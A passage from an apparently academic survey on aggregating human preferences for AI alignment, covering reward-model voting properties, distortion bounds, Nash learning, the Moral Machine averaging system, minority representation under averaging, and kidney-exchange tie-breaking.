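This matters for chatbots because a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and it tends to produce the same few ideas in many wordings. How many versions of each idea reach the annotators depends largely on what the model tends to write and how developers filter its output. Anyone who chooses the candidate answers can therefore influence the result. They can change the winner even when every annotator answers honestly, whereas one annotator among thousands who misreports will barely move the scores.

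In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They then multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers. When a paraphrase of an answer is added to the dataset, the two versions roughly split the original's weight.

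This helps in an example where D, an answer that advises leaving the matter to the doctor, replaces C. Of 100 people, 45 rank the answers A, B, D; 15 rank them A, D, B; 30 rank them B, D, A; and 10 rank them D, B, A. A beats B by 120 points to 115. Adding a paraphrase of D, with people split evenly over which version is better, gives B 75 more points and A 60 more, so B wins by 190 to 180. Halving the weight of D and its paraphrase restores the original scores of 120 for A and 115 for B.

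In the first example, however, B still leads after reweighting. If A has a weight of one half and B and C a quarter each, B has a weighted win rate of 57.5% and A has 55%. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-copies, but here all 100 annotators prefer B to C. A slightly worse version of an answer can therefore help the original to win even after reweighting.

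Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris written by a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. The model also simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward before the researchers added near-copies, and descriptions about art had the highest afterwards. Under weighted training, the averages barely changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it used simulated annotators and only one prompt, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

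The method also depends on how the developers measure similarity. A crude measure may rate two answers as similar when they differ only by the word "not" and give opposite advice. People may also disagree about whether two ethical statements mean the same thing. Some would treat "lying is wrong" and "lying is usually wrong" as paraphrases, while others would consider the difference essential. By choosing a measure, the developers decide such cases without asking the annotators.

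### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda count respects unanimity, and so does an unrestricted reward model. But real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text. Changing a feature's weight changes the scores of many answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can break unanimity. They studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their construction has three answers and a slightly altered version of each. The following numbers fit it, with "detail" and "caution" as the features:

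| Answer | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, altered | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, altered | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, altered | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty people value each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of caution at 3. The other forty value each unit of detail at −1 and don't care about caution. Everyone prefers the altered version of answer 3 to the original. The sixty lose 0.1 from the missing detail but gain 0.15 from the added caution, and the forty gain 0.1 from the missing detail.

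In the other 14 pairs, 60 people prefer the more detailed answer and 40 prefer the less detailed one. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all 15 possible pairs gives a weight of about 0.22 to detail and 0.09 to caution. With those weights, the altered version of answer 3 scores about 0.02 less than the original, so the model ranks the original higher even though all 100 people preferred the altered version.

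The theorem covers most loss functions that developers would consider, including Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues also show that every linear rule based only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair violates unanimity for some population. They offer a rule that respects unanimity by discarding any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule then fills the places from the top down, choosing for each one the answer that wins the most majority contests, out of those a linear model could put there.

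As Halpern and colleagues note, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result beyond linear models to richer kinds of reward model in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. For linear models, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on both synthetic and real data.

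In the example, the model misorders two nearly identical answers by a tiny margin, and few users would notice. Unanimity is also rare. The result matters more as a warning about theory, because it shows that a trained approximation of a voting rule can lack a good property that the rule itself has.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) finds that giving a reward model more features reduces one source of error but can add another. With few features, the model can't tell some answers apart. More features let it distinguish them, but it then also has to rank answers on which people's pooled preferences form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To fit these figures, A would need to score log 2 (about 0.69) more than B, B the same amount more than C, and C the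 same amount more than A, which is impossible. In tests on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

### What comparisons leave out

The answer that most people prefer is not always the one that does people the most good on average, because the average depends on how much each person cares, and choices between two answers reveal little about that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values answer A five points above answer B chooses A 99.3% of the time. Someone who values A fifty points above B chooses it practically always, so the two people's choices look almost the same even though the second cares ten times as much.

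More data does not solve this problem. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any training method and any size of error, there is a population of just two people whose average scores the method gets wrong by at least that much, even with unlimited comparisons. The comparisons show only the share of people who prefer each answer, and different combinations of strong and weak preferences can produce the same share.

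Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value people can lose because of this ignorance. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1. For a given population, they divide the average value people would get from the best possible model by the average value they get from the model a method produces. The method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the value they could have had.

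The distortion depends on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Some loss of value is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, when people compare A with another answer, the minority choose A 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so A is chosen 50% of the time overall. People also split evenly between any two other answers, so the comparisons don't distinguish A from the rest. But A has an average value of 0.2, while each other answer has an average value of 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will probably miss A and achieve two-fifths of the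 possible value.

Gölz and colleagues' bounds, for large β, are as follows:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |

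The exponential figure comes from a case with three answers, A, B and C. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which the original model hardly ever gives. The trained model has to stay close to the original, so in practice it can only choose between A and B. Their scores mostly reflect how each did against C, so a tiny minority who love B can give B the higher score, although A is worth far more to people on average.

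Haghtalab also co-wrote a reply that is more favourable to RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026). It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. Without any mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards is as good as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. This seems to mean that developers should ask people to compare answers that their own model is likely to produce. All these bounds describe the worst case, so they do not measure how much value people lose with any existing chatbot.

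### What a second comparison adds

People may split evenly on a question because they hold strongly opposed views, or because nobody has a strong view but everyone had to pick an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in preference data reflects lasting differences between people, forced choices, or both. The distinction matters to designers because an answer that half the users hate is worse than one that leaves everybody indifferent.

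Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show that asking each person a second question can settle a great deal. Suppose one population disagrees only about bluntness, with half for it and half against, and another disagrees only about humour. Annotators get two questions:

- One compares a blunt answer with a gentle one.
- The other compares an answer that is both blunt and funny with one that is neither.

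Each question on its own splits both populations 50 to 50, so the developers can tell them apart only by looking at each person's answers together. In the population divided over bluntness, everyone who picks the blunt answer also picks the blunt and funny one. In the population divided over humour, the choice between blunt and gentle is nearly random, so people's two choices match only about half the time.

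For linear preferences, Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average preference vector, and therefore the answer with the highest average value. One comparison can't show how much preferences vary around that average. Given enough people, the entire distribution of preferences can be found from two comparisons per person, or from one if people also say whether their preference is strong. A designer who knows this distribution could penalise answers that divide people, or choose several answers so that most people like at least one.

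The claim about averages is consistent with the proofs that comparisons can't reveal them, because Ge and colleagues add two assumptions. They assume that every preference vector has the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anybody else, and that the developers can ask about any combination of features. The first assumption may be a good one, but it amounts to a moral decision to count everyone's concerns equally and doesn't come from the data.

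A second comparison from each person helps only if training uses the link between that person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound of about β/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods treat the comparisons as separate. To use that link, developers would have to record which comparisons came from the same person, but they wouldn't need to know who that person was.

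### Training without a single ranking

Nash learning from human feedback replaces scores for individual answers with a model that predicts, for any two answers, what share of people prefer the first. Developers then set up a game between two language models, in which a model wins when people prefer its answer to the other's. They aim for the equilibrium, where no rival could win more than half the time. In practice, they train a model against versions of itself and penalise it for drifting from the original.

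For a single question, and without the penalty, the equilibrium is a voting rule that social choice theorists call maximal lotteries. In the earlier example of 23 voters, majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The equilibrium gives A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability only 1/11. Against a rival policy that always gives A, A ties, B loses by 1 vote and C wins by 7, so the average margin is (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0. The average is also zero against a policy that always gives B or always gives C.

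The method therefore varies its answers when preferences form a cycle, without resolving the cycle. It also differs from RLHF in the dying relative example. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the equilibrium is to give A every time, whether or not C is available. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still affect maximal lotteries in other cases, however close the resemblance, although exact duplicates never do.

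Always giving A is harsh on the 40 people who put it last. The model of people's preferences still contains the 60–40 split, but the chatbot's answers do not show it. Nash learning guarantees the lowest possible distortion and represents cycles faithfully, but when one answer beats every other, the chatbot gives only the majority's choice. Only the penalty for drifting allows it to sometimes give B. RLHF gave those 40 people their first choice, though partly for the bad reason that somebody had included C.

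Majority labels remove disagreement before the reward model is trained. Many developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. A 60–40 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. If answer A wins two contests, B one and C none, A comes first. Unless the developers kept the original votes, they can't later find out which answers were contentious or pass those questions to a person.

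### Annotators and users

This theory's guarantees apply only to the people who made the comparisons, or to a population from which they were randomly sampled. Annotators are seldom a random sample of a chatbot's users. They are people who accepted the work, and the developers decided where to recruit them and what instructions to give them.

A difference between annotators and users can reverse the result. Suppose the group that ranks B first makes up 40% of annotators but 70% of users. Nash learning would always give A because most annotators prefer it, even though most users prefer B. More comparisons from the same annotators would only make the developers more certain of A.

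Developers could correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons from under-represented groups. They would need to know which group each annotator belongs to and how common that group is among users. They can't know an annotator's group if the comparisons are anonymous, which is another reason to keep a description of each annotator, as Conitzer and colleagues recommend. They would also have to decide which differences between people count as groups, and whether the chatbot should represent its users or everyone its answers affect.

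## The Moral Machine car: averaging 1.3 million people's preferences

Developers who record who gave each answer can use weighted averaging instead of pooling. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* for 1,303,778 people who had said whom a driverless car should kill if its brakes failed. The resulting program can choose from any set of possible accidents.

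Like Delphi's makers, the team turned to public opinion because there are no agreed moral principles to program into a machine. They meant the car to use the program only when it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what it should do.

### From clicks to one vector

The opinions came from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each session showed a visitor 13 dilemmas with two outcomes each. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Noothigattu and colleagues turned these clicks into decisions in four steps:

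1. They collected 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 per visitor.
2. They fitted a preference vector of 23 numbers to each visitor. The numbers are weights on the features of an outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and how many there are in total.
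3. They took the plain average of all the vectors.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, the program scores each possible outcome on the average vector and picks the highest.

An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Step 2 works much like the Bradley–Terry model, except that the chance that a visitor prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* scores one point higher than *z*, the chance is 84%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 99.9%. The fitted weights are those that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.

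Suppose 100 people take part, and the car must kill either three passengers or two pedestrians. Sixty care only about the number of deaths and give each death a weight of −1. The other forty also give each death a weight of −1, but they add 4 points to any outcome in which the victims are passengers, because they think people who choose to ride in the car should bear its risks.

| Vector | Score if three passengers die | Score if two pedestrians die |
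|---|---|---|
| Sixty people | −3 | −2 |
| Forty people | +1 | −2 |
| Average of all 100 | −1.4 | −2 |

The program kills the passengers, although 60 of the 100 people lean towards sparing them. The other 40 outweigh the 60 because each of their preferences is worth three points instead of one.

In this model, a person's preferences count as strong if their choices are predictable. Applying the same rule every time produces a long vector, with large weights. Someone who hesitates and clicks inconsistently gets a shorter vector, which has less effect on the average, even if they care deeply.

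Fourteen answers are also too few to determine 23 weights. Many different vectors will usually reproduce all of a visitor's choices, and under the paper's definition of fit, lengthening any of those vectors still improves the fit. A visitor's influence therefore depends partly on technical details of the fitting. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may not be enough for accurate models. They point to later work that assumes everyone's vector comes from a common distribution, so each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's vector. This technique predicts people's choices better, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average.

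Averaging removes one fault of pooling, which is that a person who supplies most of the data can dominate the result, as contributor A did in the example of the lie. A visitor who judged a thousand dilemmas still contributed only one vector to the average.

### Why the voting rules all agree

Noothigattu and colleagues describe step 4 as a vote. They prove that the choice among common voting rules makes no difference, because plurality (most first places), the Borda count, Copeland and several others all accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner. This is surprising because three reasonable rules picked different winners in the earlier example, which had only 23 voters.

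This happens because the rules count the votes of an imaginary electorate rather than the visitors' own votes. The program generates each imaginary voter by adding random error to the scores given by the average vector, so the voters differ only by that error. If outcome *x* scores higher than *y*, any ranking with *x* above *y* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up someone's ballot, therefore cannot choose *y* and reject *x*.

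In the example of the 100 people, the average vector scores killing the passengers 0.6 points higher than sparing them, so the imaginary electorate supports killing them by 73% to 27%. Under the separate models, each of the sixty would choose to kill the passengers 16% of the time and each of the forty 99.9% of the time, which gives 49.5% overall, so a majority vote among the real participants would narrowly spare the passengers. The vote in step 4 cannot reflect the participants' disagreement because step 3 has already averaged their preferences.

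A proof also supports the plain average, but it depends on what the designers wanted to preserve. Ideally, they would have matched the full spread of visitors' rankings. They found no straightforward way to compute that, so they matched the scores instead, and the plain average vector comes closest to the mean of everyone's scores. Because they matched scores rather than rankings, forty strong preferences can outweigh sixty weak ones.

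They summarized the preferences for speed, since a car has only a split second to decide. This reason seems weak for simple dilemmas. Comparing two outcomes on all 1.3 million vectors takes about 30 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. A car could also store a random sample of a few thousand vectors and tally the choices they imply.

Averaging vectors has two advantages over the pooled reward models used for chatbots. An outcome's score depends only on its own features, so adding a near-copy of one option cannot change which of the others wins. An outcome that scores higher than another on every person's vector also scores higher on the average, so averaging never overrules a unanimous preference. In the earlier example, a linear reward model overruled all 100 annotators. Averaging their vectors would have given detail a weight of 0.2 and caution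 a weight of 1.8. The altered answer that everyone preferred would then have lost 0.02 points for detail and gained 0.09 for caution, so it would have won.

### What the tests covered

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. They measured how often it chose the same one of five outcomes as a Borda count based on those preferences. To test the learning step, they simulated 20 people who cared about 10 features. The method matched the Borda count 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. Real visitors made about 14 comparisons involving 23 features, so their vectors are probably less accurate than any of these results suggest.

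To test the averaging step separately, the team averaged the simulated people's true vectors, and accuracy rose to 93.9% as they added more people. But they had drawn all the vectors from around a single centre, so the simulated people varied a good deal without forming opposing camps. The test therefore provides little evidence about how averaging affects a minority with a distinct outlook.

The team could test only the averaging step on the real data. Nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million visitors would choose in a given dilemma, because each visitor saw only a handful of the roughly 26 million dilemmas the website drew on. The team instead compared the program's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the visitors' fitted models. Across 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore changes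 few decisions compared with letting the fitted models vote, but agreement could be just as high if those models described the visitors badly.

It looks possible to check some of the program's choices against real votes. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, two of the 13 dilemmas in a session concerned age, and there were only 8,298 different age dilemmas. If the comparisons followed this pattern, each age dilemma received more than 300 judgements on average, which would be enough to compare the program's choice with the majority's.

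### Who visited the website

The Moral Machine went viral, and its participants were self-selected. By December 2017 it had recorded 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people, a larger set than the one Noothigattu and colleagues used. Rahwan (2018), in the *Reporting Summary* for the experiment, gives demographic information for only 586,000 of these people, of whom 27% were women. They had completed an optional survey that the team added four months after the launch, and they may differ from those who skipped it.

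Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". But they note that differences between countries matched known cultural patterns. None of the six personal characteristics they examined, such as age, income and religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference. They also think the visitors resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people likely to buy driverless cars early. This is some reassurance to a manufacturer, but it is less relevant to pedestrians, who are also at risk from these cars and may not resemble the buyers.

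Countries were very unequally represented. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, the numbers ranged from 101 to 448,125. If each visitor counts equally, the largest national group has over 4,400 times the influence of the smallest, for reasons that include internet access and where the site happened to become popular. The countries also differed in outlook. Awad and colleagues found three clusters:

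- A Western cluster contained North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- A Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people.

A single average vector applies one mixture of these views everywhere.

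Some popular preferences also conflict with official ethical guidelines. Visitors strongly favoured sparing the young, but in 2017 a German government commission proposed rules that forbid any distinction by age or other personal features. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should affect who dies. They hope to add ethical and legal principles to the system over time and use the average only for cases that those principles leave open.

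Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that visitors only appeared to want lives treated unequally because the website made them choose which group to kill in every dilemma. This matters because averaging treats a principled refusal to discriminate as indifference. Suppose 60% of people think a victim's sex should never count, giving it a weight of 0, and 40% would favour women by one point. The average weight is 0.4, so the car spares the women whenever everything else is equal, even though most people wanted equal treatment.

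### What a minority gets from an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens to a minority when a system averages people's preference vectors. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with the minority forming a share α of the total. Members of each group share the same vector, and all vectors have length 1, so the two groups' vectors differ only in direction. The researchers asked how often the minority gets its way in disputed cases, where the two groups want different outcomes.

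The answer depends on angles. The difference between two outcomes can be drawn as an arrow, and a person prefers one outcome or the other depending on which side of a line through the origin the arrow falls. That line is perpendicular to the person's preference vector. Two people whose vectors are an angle *θ* apart have lines that are also *θ* apart, and they disagree only when the arrow falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. If every direction of arrow is equally likely, they disagree in 2*θ*/360 of all cases, so

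agreement = 1 − *θ*/180°.

People whose vectors are at right angles agree half the time, and people with opposite vectors never agree.

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. In a disputed case, if it doesn't give the majority's answer, it gives the minority's. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is therefore the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors.

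If the majority's vector points east and a 30% minority's points north, 90 degrees away, the average goes 0.7 units east and 0.3 north, or about 23.2 degrees north of east. The minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, the minority's vector points partly west and cancels some of the majority's. The average then goes 0.44 units east and 0.15 north, or about 18.8 degrees north of east, and the minority wins only 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of the disputes.

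| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority gets close to its proportional share of disputed cases only when there are few of them. As the groups move further apart, they disagree on more cases and the minority wins a smaller fraction of them, down to none at 180 degrees.

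Averaging still treats the minority better than a majority vote on each case, in which the minority would lose every dispute regardless of the angle. A designer could compensate by giving the minority extra weight, as some systems do for particular stakeholder groups. To win 30% of the disputes, the minority would need a weight of about 34% at 90 degrees and 42% at 150 degrees. But the designer would first have to identify the group and measure how far its values differ from the majority's.

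### When the groups misreport

So far we have assumed that both groups report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider groups that report whatever vector will bring the average closest to their true one. They look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither group could do better by changing its report.

The majority can always make the average point exactly where it wants. In the 90-degree example, an honest minority pulls the average 0.3 units north. If the majority reports a vector pointing 25.4 degrees south of east, its 70% share contributes 0.3 units south and 0.63 east. The north and south parts cancel, so the average points due east, the majority's true view.

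The majority can use the same strategy whatever the minority reports. The minority's contribution has length α, so its component perpendicular to the majority's direction has some length *s* no greater than α. The majority's contribution has length 1 − α, which is longer because α is below one half. The majority can use a component of length *s* to cancel the minority's perpendicular component and still have √((1 − α)² − *s*²) left in its own direction. The minority can oppose that by at most √(α² − *s*²), which is always smaller.

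An outcome is therefore stable only if the majority wins every dispute. If the average pointed anywhere other than the majority's true preferences, the majority could improve its position by changing its report. When the two groups' preferences are 90 degrees apart, the minority's share of the disputes falls from 26% to zero in a stable outcome. The minority has much less to gain from the same tactic. Against an honest majority, its best false report would raise its share only from 26% to 28%.

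A stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups is smaller than 180° − sin⁻¹(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. This limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and 106 degrees for a minority of 49%. At wider angles, the minority can do better by pulling the average around the other side of the circle. The majority then has to adjust its report, the minority responds, and neither ever settles. A large, strongly opposed minority can therefore keep the result unstable, but this hardly gives it representation.

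Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not collude for this to happen, as long as they know where the average points and how big the groups are. If the average points away from the majority's view, each majority member, acting alone, does best by pushing it sideways towards that view as hard as possible. Then 70% of the population is pushing one way and at most 30% the other. These pushes cannot balance, so the average can settle only at the majority's true vector.

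This is not evidence that visitors distorted the Moral Machine data. They were playing what its creators called a "serious game", and they answered dilemmas instead of reporting vectors. People would have an incentive to distort their answers if a manufacturer or government announced that a new poll would control real cars.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The restriction to two dimensions matters least. Two vectors and their average always lie in one plane, so the percentages for honest groups are the same with 23 features as with two. Feffer and colleagues also prove that any stable pair of reports must lie in that plane.

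The percentages depend on the outcomes being symmetric, meaning that every direction of difference between them is equally likely. The Moral Machine's dilemmas were not symmetric, because the website built most of them around six themes, such as age and number of lives. A minority would do better than the formula predicts if disputes mostly arose where its preferences were strong. But the majority can get its way by misreporting its preferences even without symmetry, because once the average points in the same direction as the majority's vector, the average gives the majority's answer in every case.

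Dropping the assumption of uniform groups changes more. Feffer and colleagues say the problems would not disappear if members of a group varied, but they do not calculate what would happen. Variation weakens a group because its members' vectors partly cancel each other. If a varied majority had an average vector of length 0.5, its contribution would shrink from 0.7 to 0.35, only slightly more than the 0.3 from a united minority. Unequal vector lengths have a similar effect. In the passenger and pedestrian example, a 40% minority won because its vectors were longer. The model's fixed vector length also prevents one person from outweighing everybody else by reporting a long enough vector.

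The real visitors probably did not form two such blocs. In the 90-degree example, the average departs from a majority vote in about 13% of cases. In the test on the Moral Machine data, the program departed from the vote of the fitted models in only 1.8% of two-outcome cases. The comparison is rough because the fitted models choose partly at random, but it suggests that averaging these particular vectors gave nearly the same results as majority rule, including for people in the minority.

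### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

Medians are an alternative to averaging because they resist exaggeration on a single scale. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each of the 23 numbers separately. Feffer and colleagues note that this rule is strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together sometimes can. The rule is stable in their two-group model, but it is arguably worse than averaging because the middle value of every number belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, is not strategyproof in general.

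Random dictatorship does better on both counts, because the lottery gives nobody a reason to lie and gives a minority of 30% a 30% chance of deciding. Feffer and colleagues say this solves all the problems they found with averaging, but they report serious objections to it. It leaves a great deal to chance, ignores everyone except the person drawn, and may be unsuitable for momentous decisions. A fresh draw for each accident would settle about 30% of disputes in the minority's favour over time, while a single draw for the whole fleet would settle them all in one group's favour. Feffer and colleagues do not recommend any of these rules as a complete answer, and they think people with conflicting values also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

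In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) get proportional results without a lottery by keeping the contributors' models separate and sharing out a series of decisions among them. One of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of 1, split equally among the people who approve of it, and favours the option that would leave its supporters with the smallest total load. Suppose 70 people always want one thing and 30 always want another. Each decision a group wins adds 1/70 to the load of a majority member or 1/30 to that of a minority member. The majority therefore wins the first two decisions and the minority the third, and after ten decisions the count is seven to three. More generally, if a group agrees in every round, the number of decisions that please at least one of its members is at least proportional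 to its share of the voters, rounded down.

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on the Moral Machine data by training a separate model for each country and having each model vote for its preferred outcomes in new dilemmas. They compared the results with the choices of a single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally among countries, except where countries already had very similar preferences. The experiment supports keeping models separate, but using one model per country hides any minority within a country.

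Taking turns also suits some decisions better than others. A department that hires someone every year can reasonably favour different research interests in different years. If self-driving cars followed different groups of voters in turn, two identical accidents could kill different people only because it was a different group's turn to decide, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families.

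### Voting among principles

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same data to give votes to ethical principles instead of people. They took the 51,122 visitors who had completed exactly one session of 13 dilemmas and measured how often each person's choices clearly followed each of six principles:

- save the most lives of any species
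- save the most human lives
- save the most years of human life
- sacrifice the passengers to protect pedestrians
- do the same, but avoid swerving if no such sacrifice is possible
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

They averaged these scores over all the visitors and gave each principle a proportional number of seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 members. The parliament then settled dilemmas by majority vote, by a version of the Borda count, or by letting the largest bloc decide everything. In the Borda version, members gave each outcome 1, 0 or −1 points. With only two outcomes, the main difference from a majority vote was that members could abstain, by giving 0, when their principle gave no clear verdict.

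The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The Borda count appeared to do well on average, but the results varied by about one principle from dilemma to dilemma. Kuilman and colleagues argue that calling it the best would be misleading, because the outcome depends heavily on how they turned each principle into a formula. They also warn that a rule with a good average can still produce an unacceptable decision in an unusual case.

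The list of principles affected the result before any voting. Saving five adults instead of one follows all three life-saving principles, so listing three versions of this idea gives it more seats than listing one would. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, got no seats because the researchers could not find a good formula for it. Visitors who thought in those terms were represented only by principles they may not have held.

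## Allocating kidneys and donated food: whose judgements get how much weight

People have to allocate kidneys and surplus food every day, whereas few visitors to the Moral Machine will ever decide whom a car kills. Two research teams have tried to base these allocations on people's moral judgements. One team pooled online workers' answers into a score for each type of patient. The other built a separate model for each of 23 contributors to a food charity, had the models vote, and gave some models about eight times as many votes as others.

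### Scoring patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and several sets often tie. Suppose two patients with blood type B each have a type A donor, and the only type A patient in the exchange has a type B donor. Only one of the type B patients can join a swap, and standard software picks one arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break such ties.

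The researchers first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, which patient attributes a policy should consider and which it should ignore. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health-related behaviour and general health came next, and the researchers dropped everything else, including whether a patient has dependents. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably helped it come first.

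The team then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 new workers judged every pair, choosing which patient should get the only kidney. The team pooled the 8,092 answers. Every worker supplied the same number, so none could dominate as contributor A did in the example of the lie.

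The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chatbots' reward models. Here each type of patient has a positive score *p*, and the chance that a worker prefers type *i* to type *j* is

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Only ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1 |
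| 30 | rare | past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

As with reward models, the scores put the patients in the same order as the Borda count would.

### Why nine times the score is not nine times the value

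The scores predict that 91% of workers would prefer a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank to one who drank heavily. The first patient's score is nearly ten times the second's, because the formula turns a 90% chance of being preferred into a score ratio of nine to one. But that ratio measures how many people agree, not how much they think is at stake. If the only difference between two patients was that one would live a week longer, perhaps 99% of people would choose that patient. The ratio of scores would then be 99 to 1, although hardly anyone would think that patient's life was worth 99 times as much.

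Freedman and colleagues raise this objection and limit its force by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can have transplants, then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that help that many. Without this restriction, one patient with the top score of 1 would outweigh four patients who differed only in having had skin cancer, because those four score 0.236 each. The workers' answers wouldn't justify that, since they were never asked to compare one life with several.

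The size of the scores can still matter in a tie. Suppose the exchange can help either one patient of the highest-scoring type and one of the lowest, or two of the second-highest. The first pair wins, with a total score of 1.003 against 0.472. The team also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those weights the second pair wins, by 1.998 to 1.993. In simulations, however, the two sets of weights matched almost the same proportion of each type, so the order of the types seems to matter much more for tie-breaking than the exact scores.

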